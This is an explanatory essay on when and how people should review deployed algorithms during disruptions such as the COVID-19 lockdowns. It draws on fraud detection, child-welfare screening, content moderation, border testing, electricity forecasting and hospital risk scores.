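# Human oversight of deployed AI systems during large disruptions: who should check existing algorithms, and how often

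## How a disruption makes a working algorithm unreliable

Banks use algorithms to flag suspicious card payments, hospitals use them to warn staff about patients who may be getting worse, and shops use them to decide how much stock to order. Human oversight of such a system means that people check its outputs, or the system itself, and have the authority to change what happens next. This work becomes more urgent during a disruption, which here means a pandemic, a long power cut, an economic shock, or any other sudden change that alters the conditions of many cases at once. An existing algorithm, one already in use when the disruption begins, may then start to give wrong answers even though nobody has changed it.

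### Learning from past cases

Most of these algorithms are built with machine learning. Developers collect many past cases with known outcomes, such as card payments labelled "genuine" or "fraudulent". The software finds patterns in the recorded details (amount, shop, hour, country) that separate the two groups, and applies them to new payments. Hollister (2020) explained early in the pandemic, in *Here's how to check in on your AI system*, that this works well while new cases resemble the old ones. When they no longer do, the result is dataset shift. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, define this as a mismatch between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use that makes it perform worse.

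Continually updating a model with new cases does not always keep it current. Card-fraud systems do this, often daily, and still lag. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, using a system that their industrial partner runs. Investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards to learn quickly whether a payment was fraudulent, but they have time for only a few (the paper assumes 100 cards a day). For all other payments, the bank waits for customers to complain, and counts a payment as genuine if nobody does so within a set period, perhaps a month. The outcome delay is the time between a prediction and the point when anyone can know whether it was right.

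In one of the paper's settings, full labels take seven days to arrive, and engineers refit the model each day on the latest eight days of fully labelled payments. For the first week of a lockdown, all of those payments date from before it, and the last of the old ones drop out after about two weeks. The only fresher labels come from cards that the model flagged, so a new kind of fraud that it overlooks will be slow to reach the training data.

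Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also measured the damage from a sudden change. They built ten streams of payments, each joining two non-consecutive months, and compared the share of checked cards that were fraudulent before and after the join. With a model refitted daily on the delayed labels, that share fell by 12.5% in relative terms. With their own design, which gives more weight to investigators' recent answers, the fall was 7.7%. No pandemic occurred between those months, so the figures are a poor guide to how large the fall would be in a lockdown. They do show that daily updating reduces the problem but does not remove it.

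### A fraud detector in lockdown

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 card payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. (The 0.2% rate matches the online payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied; the other numbers are invented to keep the sums easy.) The bank's detector catches 80% of frauds, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine payments, which is its false positive rate. Investigators therefore receive 160 real frauds and about 100 false alarms each day. Of those 260 alerts, 62% are correct, and this share is the detector's positive predictive value.

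When the government orders a lockdown, conditions can change in several ways. Researchers' names for these changes vary a good deal, as Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) complained in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, so the descriptions matter more than the names.

A disruption can make an algorithm less reliable by changing the mix of cases it sees. Suppose one payment in ten used to go to an online shop that was new to the customer. The detector had fewer of these payments to learn from, so it wrongly flags 0.55% of them, against 0.05% of all others. Suppose also that fraud is equally common and equally easy to catch in both groups. New shops then account for 55 of the 100 false alarms. In lockdown, four payments in ten go to new shops, and false alarms rise to 250. Investigators now face 410 alerts, of which 39% are correct. The detector is as accurate as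 before on each type of payment, but more payments are now of the type it handles worse. This is usually called covariate shift, which means that the inputs change while the chance of fraud, given the same inputs, stays the same.

Next, leave the mix alone and let fraud become rarer. With shops shut, thieves have fewer tills at which to use a stolen card, and frauds fall from 200 a day to 50. The detector still catches 80% of them, which makes 40, and it still raises about 100 false alarms, because there are as many genuine payments as ever. Positive predictive value drops to 29%. In general, with sensitivity s, false positive rate f and a share p of payments that are fraudulent:

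positive predictive value = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

When the thing an algorithm looks for becomes rarer, true positives fall with it while false alarms hardly change, so a smaller share of its positive results is correct. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* (2020) gives the example of a medical test that detects 90% of people with a condition and clears 80% of those without it. When half the people tested have the condition, 82% of positive results are correct, but when one in twenty has it, only 19% are. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues saw something similar in real payments. All their classifiers looked most precise in the month with the most fraudulent cards and did poorly in the month with the fewest.

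A fourfold fall in fraud is larger than any in the European record. The European Central Bank's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021* (2023) puts fraud at 0.026% of card payments by number in 2020 and 0.021% in 2021, and attributes the decline largely to stronger checks on customers' identity. For the detector above, that change would lower positive predictive value from about 17% to about 14%. The formula also assumes that sensitivity and the false positive rate stay constant, but in practice both can vary with how common a condition is, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (2021).

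A rise in fraud can also mislead, by making the detector appear to have improved. If frauds double to 400 a day, positive predictive value rises to 76%, but the number of frauds the detector misses also doubles, from 40 to 80.

This is called label shift, or prior probability shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the second name only for problems where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. They put card fraud in the opposite class, where the inputs cause the outcome, which seems debatable because a thief's possession of the card causes the odd purchases. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) defines label shift without the causal condition.

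A disruption can also change which payments suggest fraud, even if the mix of payments and the number of frauds stay the same. Before the lockdown, a large order of power tools from an unfamiliar shop was a fair sign of a stolen card. In lockdown, householders with spare time place those orders, and thieves move to the grocery deliveries that the detector learned not to flag. The overall pattern of payments is unchanged, so the detector raises the same 260 alerts. If only 60 of them are now frauds, positive predictive value falls to 23%, and the detector misses 140 frauds a day instead of 40. A bank that monitored only its inputs and its alert count would not notice the change.

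Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this concept shift and rank it the hardest kind of shift that anyone had tackled. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) attributes the difficulty to the change not being reflected in the model's training data, so the model has to learn again, possibly from new labelled cases. Outcome delay makes those cases slow to arrive. Fraud detectors face some concept shift all the time because, as *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out, thieves whose attempts fail keep changing them until one works. A lockdown also changes how genuine customers behave, in the same week. Hospitals had the same problem, most clearly in April 2020, when COVID-19 changed what a fever implied and led to false sepsis alerts.

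The last possibility is that a factor the bank never recorded becomes decisive. Of 1,000 first-time grocery orders to a new address, for example, half might come from towns in lockdown, where 1 of the 500 is a fraud, and half from other towns, where 25 of the 500 are. If the payment record has no field for lockdown, the detector cannot distinguish the two groups, and the best score it can give any of these orders is the average risk, 2.6%. That is thirteen times the actual risk in the locked-down towns and about half the actual risk in the others. Collecting more records without that field will not help. Hollister thought such new factors call for a redesign of the system, which could be anything from a small tweak to a complete overhaul. In the bank's own figures the problem would look much like concept shift, and engineers could retrain the model several times before someone asked what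 information was missing.

A real lockdown would bring several of these changes at once. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) warns that combined shifts are hard to diagnose and that a remedy for one kind of shift cannot fix the combination. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such combinations were rarer than shifts of a single kind, and impossible to solve. After 2020, it is hard to believe that they are rarer, at least during disruptions.

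It is less clear how badly fraud detectors suffered. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training* (2020), a digest of an MIT Technology Review report, listed fraud detection among the systems that pandemic shopping had disrupted. But the report itself, which The Lowdown Blog reposted as *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models* (2020), quoted David Excell, founder of the fraud-detection firm Featurespace, saying roughly the opposite. He said customers had narrowed their old habits, skipping the expensive items and unfamiliar places that tend to raise suspicion, and his engineers had needed to step in only for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools. Excell was talking about his own product, so his account calls for some caution, but the mechanism is plausible. It also fits *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), which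 concludes from practitioners' reports that some shifts do no harm and some failures produce no detectable shift.

### Correct outputs that nobody can handle

A bank can also leave fraud uninvestigated when its detector has not degraded. Suppose customers move online and payments double to 200,000 a day, with the same mix, fraud rate and error rates. The detector now raises 520 alerts a day, and 62% of them are right, as before. But half the investigators are ill, so the team can clear only 130 alerts a day instead of 260. Each day 390 alerts go unread, and about 240 of those are real frauds.

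The detector performs well here on every statistical measure, and retraining it would not help. The problem is the procedure for handling its alerts. That procedure may get worse under pressure, since Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that investigators may ignore further alerts once too many have proved false. A similar problem arose in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when Waymo's driverless cars sent requests for human confirmation faster than staff could answer them.

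### Language models and the cutoff date

Systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can become unreliable for a simpler reason. Developers train these models on text up to a cutoff date, so the models contain no information about a disruption that starts later. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model as encoding facts as they stood on the cutoff date.

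The cutoff can also be earlier than users think. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events and looked for the date at which the answers suddenly got worse. For Grok-4, which xAI released in summer 2025, that date was in late 2024. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it was in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff OpenAI had declared.

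Outdated information in an otherwise sensible answer is more worrying than a refusal to answer, which does little harm. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action, it relied on older, laxer American limits and gave no sign of doubt, although the European Union had set a stricter limit in February 2024. Web search helps if the system uses it, but a question may contain nothing that marks it as time-sensitive. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They* (2026) recounts a test by Wired magazine in which ChatGPT denied that American forces had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, a few hours after they did so in January 2026.

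### Case review, system review and retraining

In a case review, a person checks a single output, before or after it takes effect, as when an investigator rings a cardholder about one payment. A system review examines whether the algorithm as a whole still works and should stay in use. Finlayson and colleagues describe both levels in a hospital, where clinicians flag predictions that clash with their own judgement and a governance committee then examines the model more formally.

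Good case review does not make up for missing system review. In the concept-shift example, investigators could check all 260 alerts without one mistake and stop all 60 frauds among them, and 140 others would still go through, because nobody reviews a payment that the detector has passed. What case reviews do supply is evidence. Here are the daily figures for each version of the example in which the totals change:

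| What the lockdown changes | Alerts | Frauds among the alerts | Positive predictive value | Frauds the detector misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 260 | 160 | 62% | 40 |
| Mix of payments | 410 | 160 | 39% | 40 |
| Frequency of fraud | 140 | 40 | 29% | 10 |
| Relation between payments and fraud | 260 | 60 | 23% | 140 |
| Number of payments | 520 | 320 | 62% | 80 |

If investigators keep up with the alerts, their records supply every column but the last within a day or so. The last column can be filled in only after the outcome delay. A manager who knew only that positive predictive value had fallen could not tell a harmless fall in fraud from a wave of fraud that the detector no longer catches. The manager would also need at least the alert count, and probably some knowledge of how shoppers and thieves were behaving.

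Retraining a model, which means refitting it to newer cases, is a remedy that may follow a system review. It does not replace the review, so a model that retrains itself every night is still unreviewed if nobody has looked at the result. Finlayson and colleagues also list recalibration (adjusting the model's risk scores to a new frequency of the outcome) and temporary deactivation as remedies. Leest and colleagues add that the right response to an alarming statistic is sometimes to repair a broken data feed or to wait. On retailers' stock models, Hollister said in May 2020 that nobody knew whether the new buying habits would last long enough to repay the cost of modelling them.

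## Deciding whether people should take back decisions

When a disruption makes an algorithm unreliable, the organisation that runs it can hand its decisions back to people. At the bank, investigators would then choose which payments to stop, using the detector's score as one clue among several or ignoring it. Two articles from the pandemic years called for more human oversight, but only one raised this option. In May 2020, Hollister expected that organisations would need more oversight in the short term, and that people might even have to take "a leading role for a while". New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022), by two hospital researchers, urged organisations to double-check how their pre-pandemic algorithms were performing, especially for Black Americans and other minorities, and to retrain any that did badly. A bank could do both without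 returning any decisions to its investigators.

### The argument for human judgement

Neither article sets out its reasoning in full. With the implied steps filled in, the argument for handing decisions back runs roughly like this:

1. The algorithm learned its patterns under conditions that no longer hold.
2. People can use information that the algorithm does not have.
3. People can reason about causes they have never met before, whereas a machine-learning system needs many new examples.
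4. Until conditions settle or engineers rebuild the algorithm, people will therefore make better decisions than it does.

There is good evidence that patterns go out of date. The New America writers studied an algorithm that identifies very ill cancer patients so that doctors can talk to them about end-of-life care. During the pandemic, it was 30% less likely to identify a patient who needed that conversation. They think missing data was part of the reason. Before 2020, a patient who rarely saw a doctor was probably healthy, but during the pandemic many sick people stayed away from hospitals, so their records contained less data.

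However, an algorithm can get worse and still be better than the people who would replace it, because their experience also predates the disruption. An investigator who has spent ten years learning to distrust large orders of power tools will misjudge them in lockdown, just as the detector does. Hollister conceded that people were also struggling to understand the new conditions, and gave no evidence that they are nevertheless "better-equipped" than AI in most novel situations.

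People also tire, and two people may decide the same case differently. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) mention in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that judges vary widely in how far they follow risk scores, and cite decades of research in which statistical models predicted better than human experts. That research is a reason to presume that models predict better, but it mostly concerns ordinary conditions, so it does not settle what happens in a disruption.

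### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

De-Arteaga and her co-authors also provide some of the best field evidence that people can use information an algorithm lacks. They studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether reports of possible child abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from public records on the family. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the software labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

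The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs, so a family with a history with the authorities could appear to have none. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were well off. The researchers recalculated the score each call should have had and compared it with the score the worker saw and with the worker's decision. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals.

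Workers chose to investigate 66% of all calls labelled mandatory for investigation, but only 57% of those labelled that way by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often right, since social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the calls scored too low, compared with 15% of the others.

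The workers were worse at recognising scores that were too high, and clearly recognised them only in the top band. This matters in a disruption that produces many false alarms, because the reviewers' main task is then to dismiss alerts. The workers still followed a mistaken "mandatory" label more than half the time, although some of those families may have needed a visit for reasons that no score captured.

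De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still open the county's records, which were correct, and hear what the caller said. The workers had also learned the job before the score existed. The researchers leave open whether staff hired afterwards would do as well.

A disruption would take away some of these advantages. If schools closed, teachers would see fewer children and make fewer reports. The workers' records would still be accurate, but the lack of a recent report would no longer be much reassurance about a family. At the real hotline, only the software had gone wrong, and the workers knew as much about families as before.

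The study's measure of error would also fail in a disruption. The researchers judged a displayed score wrong when it differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. That is reasonable when only the inputs are faulty. In a disruption, the inputs may be correct but the model out of date, so a worker who moved towards the recalculated score would be moving towards another wrong answer. The study therefore supports the claim about extra information quite well, but it cannot show that people cope better than algorithms with conditions that are new to both.

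### Moderation with fewer people

YouTube and Facebook use software to find posts that may break their rules, and people to judge many of those posts. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, both companies sent reviewers home and relied more on the software.

According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, its reviewers find in a normal quarter that millions of videos flagged by its software break no rule. Without enough reviewers, the company saw two options. It could limit removals to what the remaining staff could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos online. Or it could let the software remove more on its own, knowing that harmless videos would go too. It chose the second, and accepted an especially high rate of mistakes on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

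Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the number of removals, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* the number of appeals, both from the company's enforcement report. Together with YouTube's own reinstatement rates, they give this picture:

| YouTube, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
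| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The last row gives only the minimum share of removals that were mistakes, since fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. We also can't assume that half of all removals were mistakes, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. YouTube had stopped issuing strikes (formal warnings that count against an account) for most removals that no person had reviewed. This was fairer to uploaders but gave them less reason to appeal, so it may have hidden some errors.

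In return, the company did remove videos faster. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, pointed out that 44% of the removed videos were taken down before anyone watched them, and that more than 70% had fewer than ten views. But by September YouTube was planning to give human reviewers a larger share of the work again, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重*.

Facebook's enforcement fell in some areas and rose in others. The company took action on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury because it had fewer reviewers, according to its vice president for integrity (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*). On the Facebook platform alone, the number fell from 1.7 million in the first quarter to 911,000 in the second (Gizmodo, *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*). Staff could not review the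 most graphic material at home, so the company began bringing a small number of them back into offices to review it, according to Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020).

Rosen also explained that people's decisions on such posts help improve the software that finds identical and near-identical copies. Losing a reviewer can therefore affect how well the software finds copies, as well as the posts that person would have judged.

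The shortage of reviewers probably does not explain the whole fall. Gizmodo put the figure for the last quarter of 2019 at 5 million, so most of the fall came before the first full quarter of the pandemic. The rebound on Instagram, which Facebook owns, fits Rosen's account better. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) reports that Instagram acted on 277,400 suicide and self-injury posts in the second quarter and 1.3 million in the third, after many reviewers had returned to work. Action on child nudity and sexual exploitation roughly doubled, from 481,000 posts to 1.0 million. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* lists later revisions to some of the 2020 figures, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than the exact counts.

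By contrast, the number of hate speech posts Facebook acted on rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, which Rosen credited to better detection software in several languages. It is hard to say how many of those removals were mistakes, because Facebook could not always offer appeals that quarter. The company also could not estimate how much violent or adult material users were still seeing. With fewer people reviewing cases, it had less evidence of whether its software was working.

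The moderation figures are strong evidence that reviewers had been catching a great many errors, but much weaker evidence that people handle novel situations better than software does. YouTube deliberately set its software to remove content more readily, which would have produced more wrongful removals in any year, and neither company reported that its software had become worse at judging a given post.

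### Reasoning about a new cause at the border

Travel rules in the summer of 2020 are a fairer test of whether people can reason through new conditions. Governments had to decide which arriving travellers were most likely to bring in COVID-19. Nearly all European governments used published figures for each country of origin, such as recorded cases or deaths per head. This seems sensible, because a country with more recorded cases should send more infected travellers.

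In *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues used test results from the Greek border to check whether models trained on fourteen days of published figures could identify the countries where more than 0.5% of arriving travellers without symptoms were infected. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. Countries tested their populations in different ways, and published case numbers typically lagged about nine days behind infections among travellers. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, a later chapter by Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, adds that tourists were probably younger, wealthier and more willing to take risks than the people tested in their home countries. Officials could therefore reason about an unfamiliar cause and still settle on a rule that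 barely worked, such as judging countries by their published figures.

Greece instead used Eva, a system designed by the same researchers. From August to November 2020, Eva chose which travellers to test at all 40 points of entry. Travellers filled in a form at least a day before arrival. Eva sorted them into types, mainly by country and region, and estimated each type's infection rate from the last fourteen days of test results. It allocated most tests to the types that seemed riskiest and kept some for types whose risk was uncertain. Results came back within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva used them in its next estimates.

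Eva's tests on uncertain types avoid a weakness of the fraud detector described earlier, which gets new labels only from payments it already suspects. If Eva had tested only the types with high estimates, it would have had no recent results for the others within days and could have missed an outbreak among them.

Over the peak season, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have found with the same number of tests, and in October 1.36 times as many. Compared with testing guided by published figures, it found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many in the peak season and at most 1.14 times as many in October, when fewer people arrived and Greece could test a larger share of them. The New America writers cite Eva as a model for the future, with "four times greater accuracy" than random testing, but in the original figures four is the top of a range of two to four that applies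 only to the busiest travel.

The researchers estimated these ratios by reweighting Eva's own results, because nobody ran random testing alongside Eva. For example, if Eva tested half of the travellers of a certain type and random testing would have tested a tenth, they counted each infection found in that group as one fifth of an infection under random testing. This method is standard and probably fair here, since Eva tested at least a few travellers of every type.

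Eva is imperfect evidence against the argument for human judgement. The researchers built it for the pandemic, so it did not rely on pre-pandemic patterns, and they compared it with random testing and fixed rules, not with border officers choosing whom to test. People also kept part of the decision. Eva could recommend that travellers from a country should show a negative test before arrival, but the Greek COVID-19 taskforce and the prime minister's office made the final decision, because officials wanted to be able to weigh other factors.

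### Electricity forecasts in lockdown

Electricity forecasting provides a closer comparison, with an existing algorithm that adapts. Grid operators must match production to demand, so suppliers forecast demand a day or more ahead. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tested the kind of model that their employer, the electricity company EDF, relies on. It predicts demand for each half-hour from the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature and recent demand. During lockdown, weekday demand began to resemble Saturday demand, and the model kept predicting too much.

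The researchers kept the patterns that the model had learned before the lockdown and let a small set of weights on those patterns change as new readings arrived. They used a Kalman filter, a method that corrects the weights after every forecast:

new weights = old weights + gain × (actual demand − forecast demand)

The gain sets how fast the model adapts. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 1, and predicts 60 gigawatts every day. Actual demand then drops to 54, so the right weight is now 0.9. If each day's correction closes a tenth of the gap, the forecast is still about 5% too high after a week. If it closes half the gap, the forecast is within 1.5% after three days. But a model that adapts so fast will also overreact to public holidays and odd readings in ordinary times. Obst and colleagues therefore tried a version that jumps only once. They gave it the date of the lockdown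 and set it to allow for a large change on that day.

The table gives the average error of several of their methods, as a percentage of demand:

| Method | Before lockdown | First month | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with fixed weights | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Weights that adapt | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Weights that adapt, given the lockdown date | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
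| Combination of methods, without the Saturday rule | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Combination of methods, with the Saturday rule | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Adapting without help removed about a quarter of the first month's error, while adding the date of the lockdown, which every French adult knew, removed over 40%. The Saturday rule came from a correct observation about lockdown life, but on its own it did worse than the outdated model because its forecasts were too low. Combined with methods whose forecasts were too high, it produced the best result for the first month. The researchers also used the change in demand from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. This reduced the typical error on the first two days from 3,005 megawatts to 1,984, but by the second month it was making the forecasts worse, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

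People and adaptive algorithms are only partly alternatives, because the algorithms also rely on what people notice. Someone had to see that weekdays looked like Saturdays and that Italy was a week ahead. A forecaster who uses that knowledge to correct predictions by hand has to do it for 48 half-hours a day, while entering a date in the model's settings improves all of them at once. Hollister's own example of people taking the lead also combines the two. Fact-checkers identified each new false claim about COVID-19, and Facebook's software then looked for its many variations.

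Obst and colleagues ran their comparison after the event and used recorded temperatures instead of weather forecasts, which makes every method in the table look more accurate. A competition that required forecasts before the outcomes were known was a harder test. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes how a similar approach won it, predicting demand in an undisclosed place 16 to 40 hours ahead. But the judges scored forecasts for January and February 2021, when any method could learn from ten months of pandemic data. The winners also admit to some trial and error, and they report results for a version they improved afterwards.

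EDF's human forecasters had to correct the model by hand in the first weeks of lockdown. Obst and colleagues mention this but give no error figures for the corrected forecasts. Those figures would have been valuable because a direct test of the argument for human judgement requires the algorithm's output, the person's decision and the eventual outcome for the same cases during the same disruption. The hotline study comes closest to having all three, but it took place in normal times.

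### When each answer holds

An adaptive algorithm needs fast and fairly complete feedback. A grid operator learns within a day how much electricity people used, and Greek laboratories returned test results within two days. Bastani and colleagues consider fast, reliable results necessary for their method to work. The results must also cover cases that the algorithm did not flag, either because every outcome becomes known, as with electricity, or because someone reserves tests for those cases, as in Greece. The organisation must also be able to tolerate errors while the algorithm adapts. In France, even the best combination had about twice as much error in the first month of lockdown as before. A retailer's stock model could meet these conditions, since sales figures arrive daily and overstocking seldom does serious harm.

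The case for returning decisions to people is stronger when outcomes take months to appear, when people have relevant information the model lacks, and when they have time to consider it. The cancer algorithm is a good candidate. It may be a long time before anyone knows whether a patient it passed over was dying, and a doctor who knows that the patient has been avoiding the hospital can give the sparse record less weight. The child-welfare hotline is another, provided that workers can still open the records and question the caller, and that someone tells them how the disruption has changed what the records mean.

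Handing decisions to reviewers achieves much less if they see only what the algorithm sees. A bank investigator with only the payment record can add just a general belief about lockdown, for example that orders for power tools are now innocent. The bank would do better to test that belief once and build it into the model than to have each investigator apply it differently. An investigator who can ring the cardholder can get information the algorithm lacks, so human control makes sense for those payments.

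Some systems meet neither set of conditions, because outcomes take a long time to appear and people have little information the model lacks. Their owners have to decide which mistakes they would rather make, as YouTube did. YouTube's choice was easier than most because it could restore a video after an appeal. An agency that wrongly stops someone's benefits may be able to repay the money, but not in time for the rent, so it has a stronger reason to delay the decision until a staff member has found out more.

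## Choosing which algorithms to check first

A hospital group or a large bank may run dozens of algorithms, and in the first week of a disruption it will not have enough people to review them all. To decide which to check first, an organisation needs an inventory, a list of every algorithm in use with a few facts about each. Some organisations are legally required to keep one.

### What the inventory should record

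An entry should give the algorithm's purpose, supplier, inputs and owner (the person who answers for it). It should also give the period its training data come from, the people who act on its output, and the fallback (the procedure staff will follow if someone pauses the algorithm).

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) contains most of the information needed for an entry on the Care Assessment Needs score. The Veterans Health Administration (VA), which provides health care to American military veterans, uses this score to estimate the chance that a patient will enter hospital or die within 90 days. Developers trained the version in the study on records from 2016, and the VA began using it in January 2019 and runs it every week. Its inputs are demographic details, diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results, vital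 signs and past use of health services. Staff use the scores to plan care for high-risk patients, and several offices use them to track how many of those patients receive palliative care, so an error can affect that count as well as a patient's care.

The supplier matters because a buyer may not know how the algorithm works. In *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) warn that banks can find bought-in models harder to interpret and monitor, since people outside the bank hold the detailed knowledge of how they were built. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that outside suppliers provided a third of the AI applications in its survey, up from 17% in 2022. A bank that has to ask its supplier which years the training data cover would do better to ask before a disruption, when fewer of the supplier's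 other customers are asking.

If staff have a workable fallback, they can pause a doubtful algorithm and review it later. Otherwise, it will keep producing outputs until someone checks it, so algorithms without a fallback are more urgent to check.

### Hollister's two questions

Because of outcome delay, an algorithm's problems may take a long time to show. Hollister recommended anticipating them by asking a subject-matter expert two questions about each system. The expert should understand the setting in which the algorithm works and how the disruption has changed it. Hollister considered this understanding more important than technical knowledge of AI.

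The expert first checks whether current conditions still resemble those in which the training data was collected. For the VA score in April 2020, they clearly did not. Its training records came from 2016, when patients visited clinics in person and hospitals carried out planned operations as usual.

The other question concerns the system's design, including which factors it considers, what it assumes about cause and effect, and whether anything new is missing. The VA score uses past appointments and admissions, but it had no input for the fear of infection and the cancelled clinics that reduced both during the pandemic. A nurse who manages a clinic could point this out without seeing any code.

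In a lockdown, however, an honest expert will find something out of date in almost every algorithm, so the expert's answers alone do not rank them. A quick trial on recent cases can help rank them. According to the New America article, American Express had developed a fraud detector that performed 30% better than its older ones. Tests before the launch showed that pandemic shopping would have set off far too many alerts, and the company delayed the launch by nearly a year. A bank can run the same kind of test on a detector already in use by counting the alerts that last week's payments produced, which does not require any confirmed frauds.

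### How much worse did algorithms get?

Kolla and colleagues took the last score of each December from 2016 to 2020, for about 5.5 million veterans a year, and checked which veterans had entered hospital or died by the following March. They counted the top tenth of scores as high-risk, a cut-off that several VA operations use. No measure of performance changed significantly between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Between the 2019 and 2020 scores, positive predictive value fell from 15.7% to 14.3%, and the researchers estimate that the VA had about 7,122 more false positives. That estimate is uncertain because the margin of error on the change in the false positive rate includes zero.

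The 90 days after the December 2019 scores ran into late March 2020, so the "before" figure already includes the start of the pandemic. The yearly figures in the study also show a larger fall one year earlier, from about 18.4% for the 2018 scores to 15.7% for the 2019 scores. The pandemic can explain only part of that fall. The share of veterans who entered hospital or died fell by about a fifth, from 3.9% to 3.1%. Lockdowns affected roughly the last two of the thirteen weeks, and even if nobody had entered hospital or died in those two weeks, the share would have fallen by only about 15%. Kolla and colleagues mention better data, new diagnostic criteria and a different mix of patients as other reasons why an outcome can become rarer.

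Most of the damage seems to come from label shift, as when fraud became rarer in the bank example. Veterans scored as high-risk in 2018 were about 4.7 times as likely as the average veteran to enter hospital or die. For those scored in 2020, the ratio was about 4.8, so the algorithm was still picking out the right people about as well as before. When the researchers retrained it without the inputs that had changed most, its performance fell just as much. However, the algorithm's risk estimates for the highest-scoring veterans became less accurate.

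The cancer algorithm described in the New America article got much worse during the pandemic. The article's figure comes from *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which examined 237,336 appointments at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics. The algorithm flags patients whose predicted risk of dying within 180 days is at least 10%. Before the pandemic, it flagged 58.8% of the patients who died within that time. From June to December 2020, it flagged 42.3%, a relative fall of 28%, which the article rounded to 30%.

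The patients' ages, other illnesses and death rate were similar throughout, so the general rise in deaths, which the New America writers also blame for algorithms' failures, cannot be the reason here. But the share of appointments with no recent laboratory test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, and the algorithm gave those patients an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for the others. On those averages, the additional untested patients would account for about 0.8 points of the 2.2-point fall in the average score, so missing tests were probably an important cause but not the only one. Parikh and colleagues also suspect the move to telephone and video appointments, which rose from almost none to a quarter of the total.

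Two studies at a university hospital in Munich found a sharper but briefer decline in research models that predict death after surgery. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) used a precision-recall score, which is roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over stricter and looser alarm settings. For one model trained on pre-pandemic cases, this score fell from 0.144 to 0.074 in April and May 2020, then returned to 0.150 over the summer. The death rate stayed close to 1%, but the mix of patients changed because the hospital postponed planned operations, and emergencies rose from 18% of cases to 23%.

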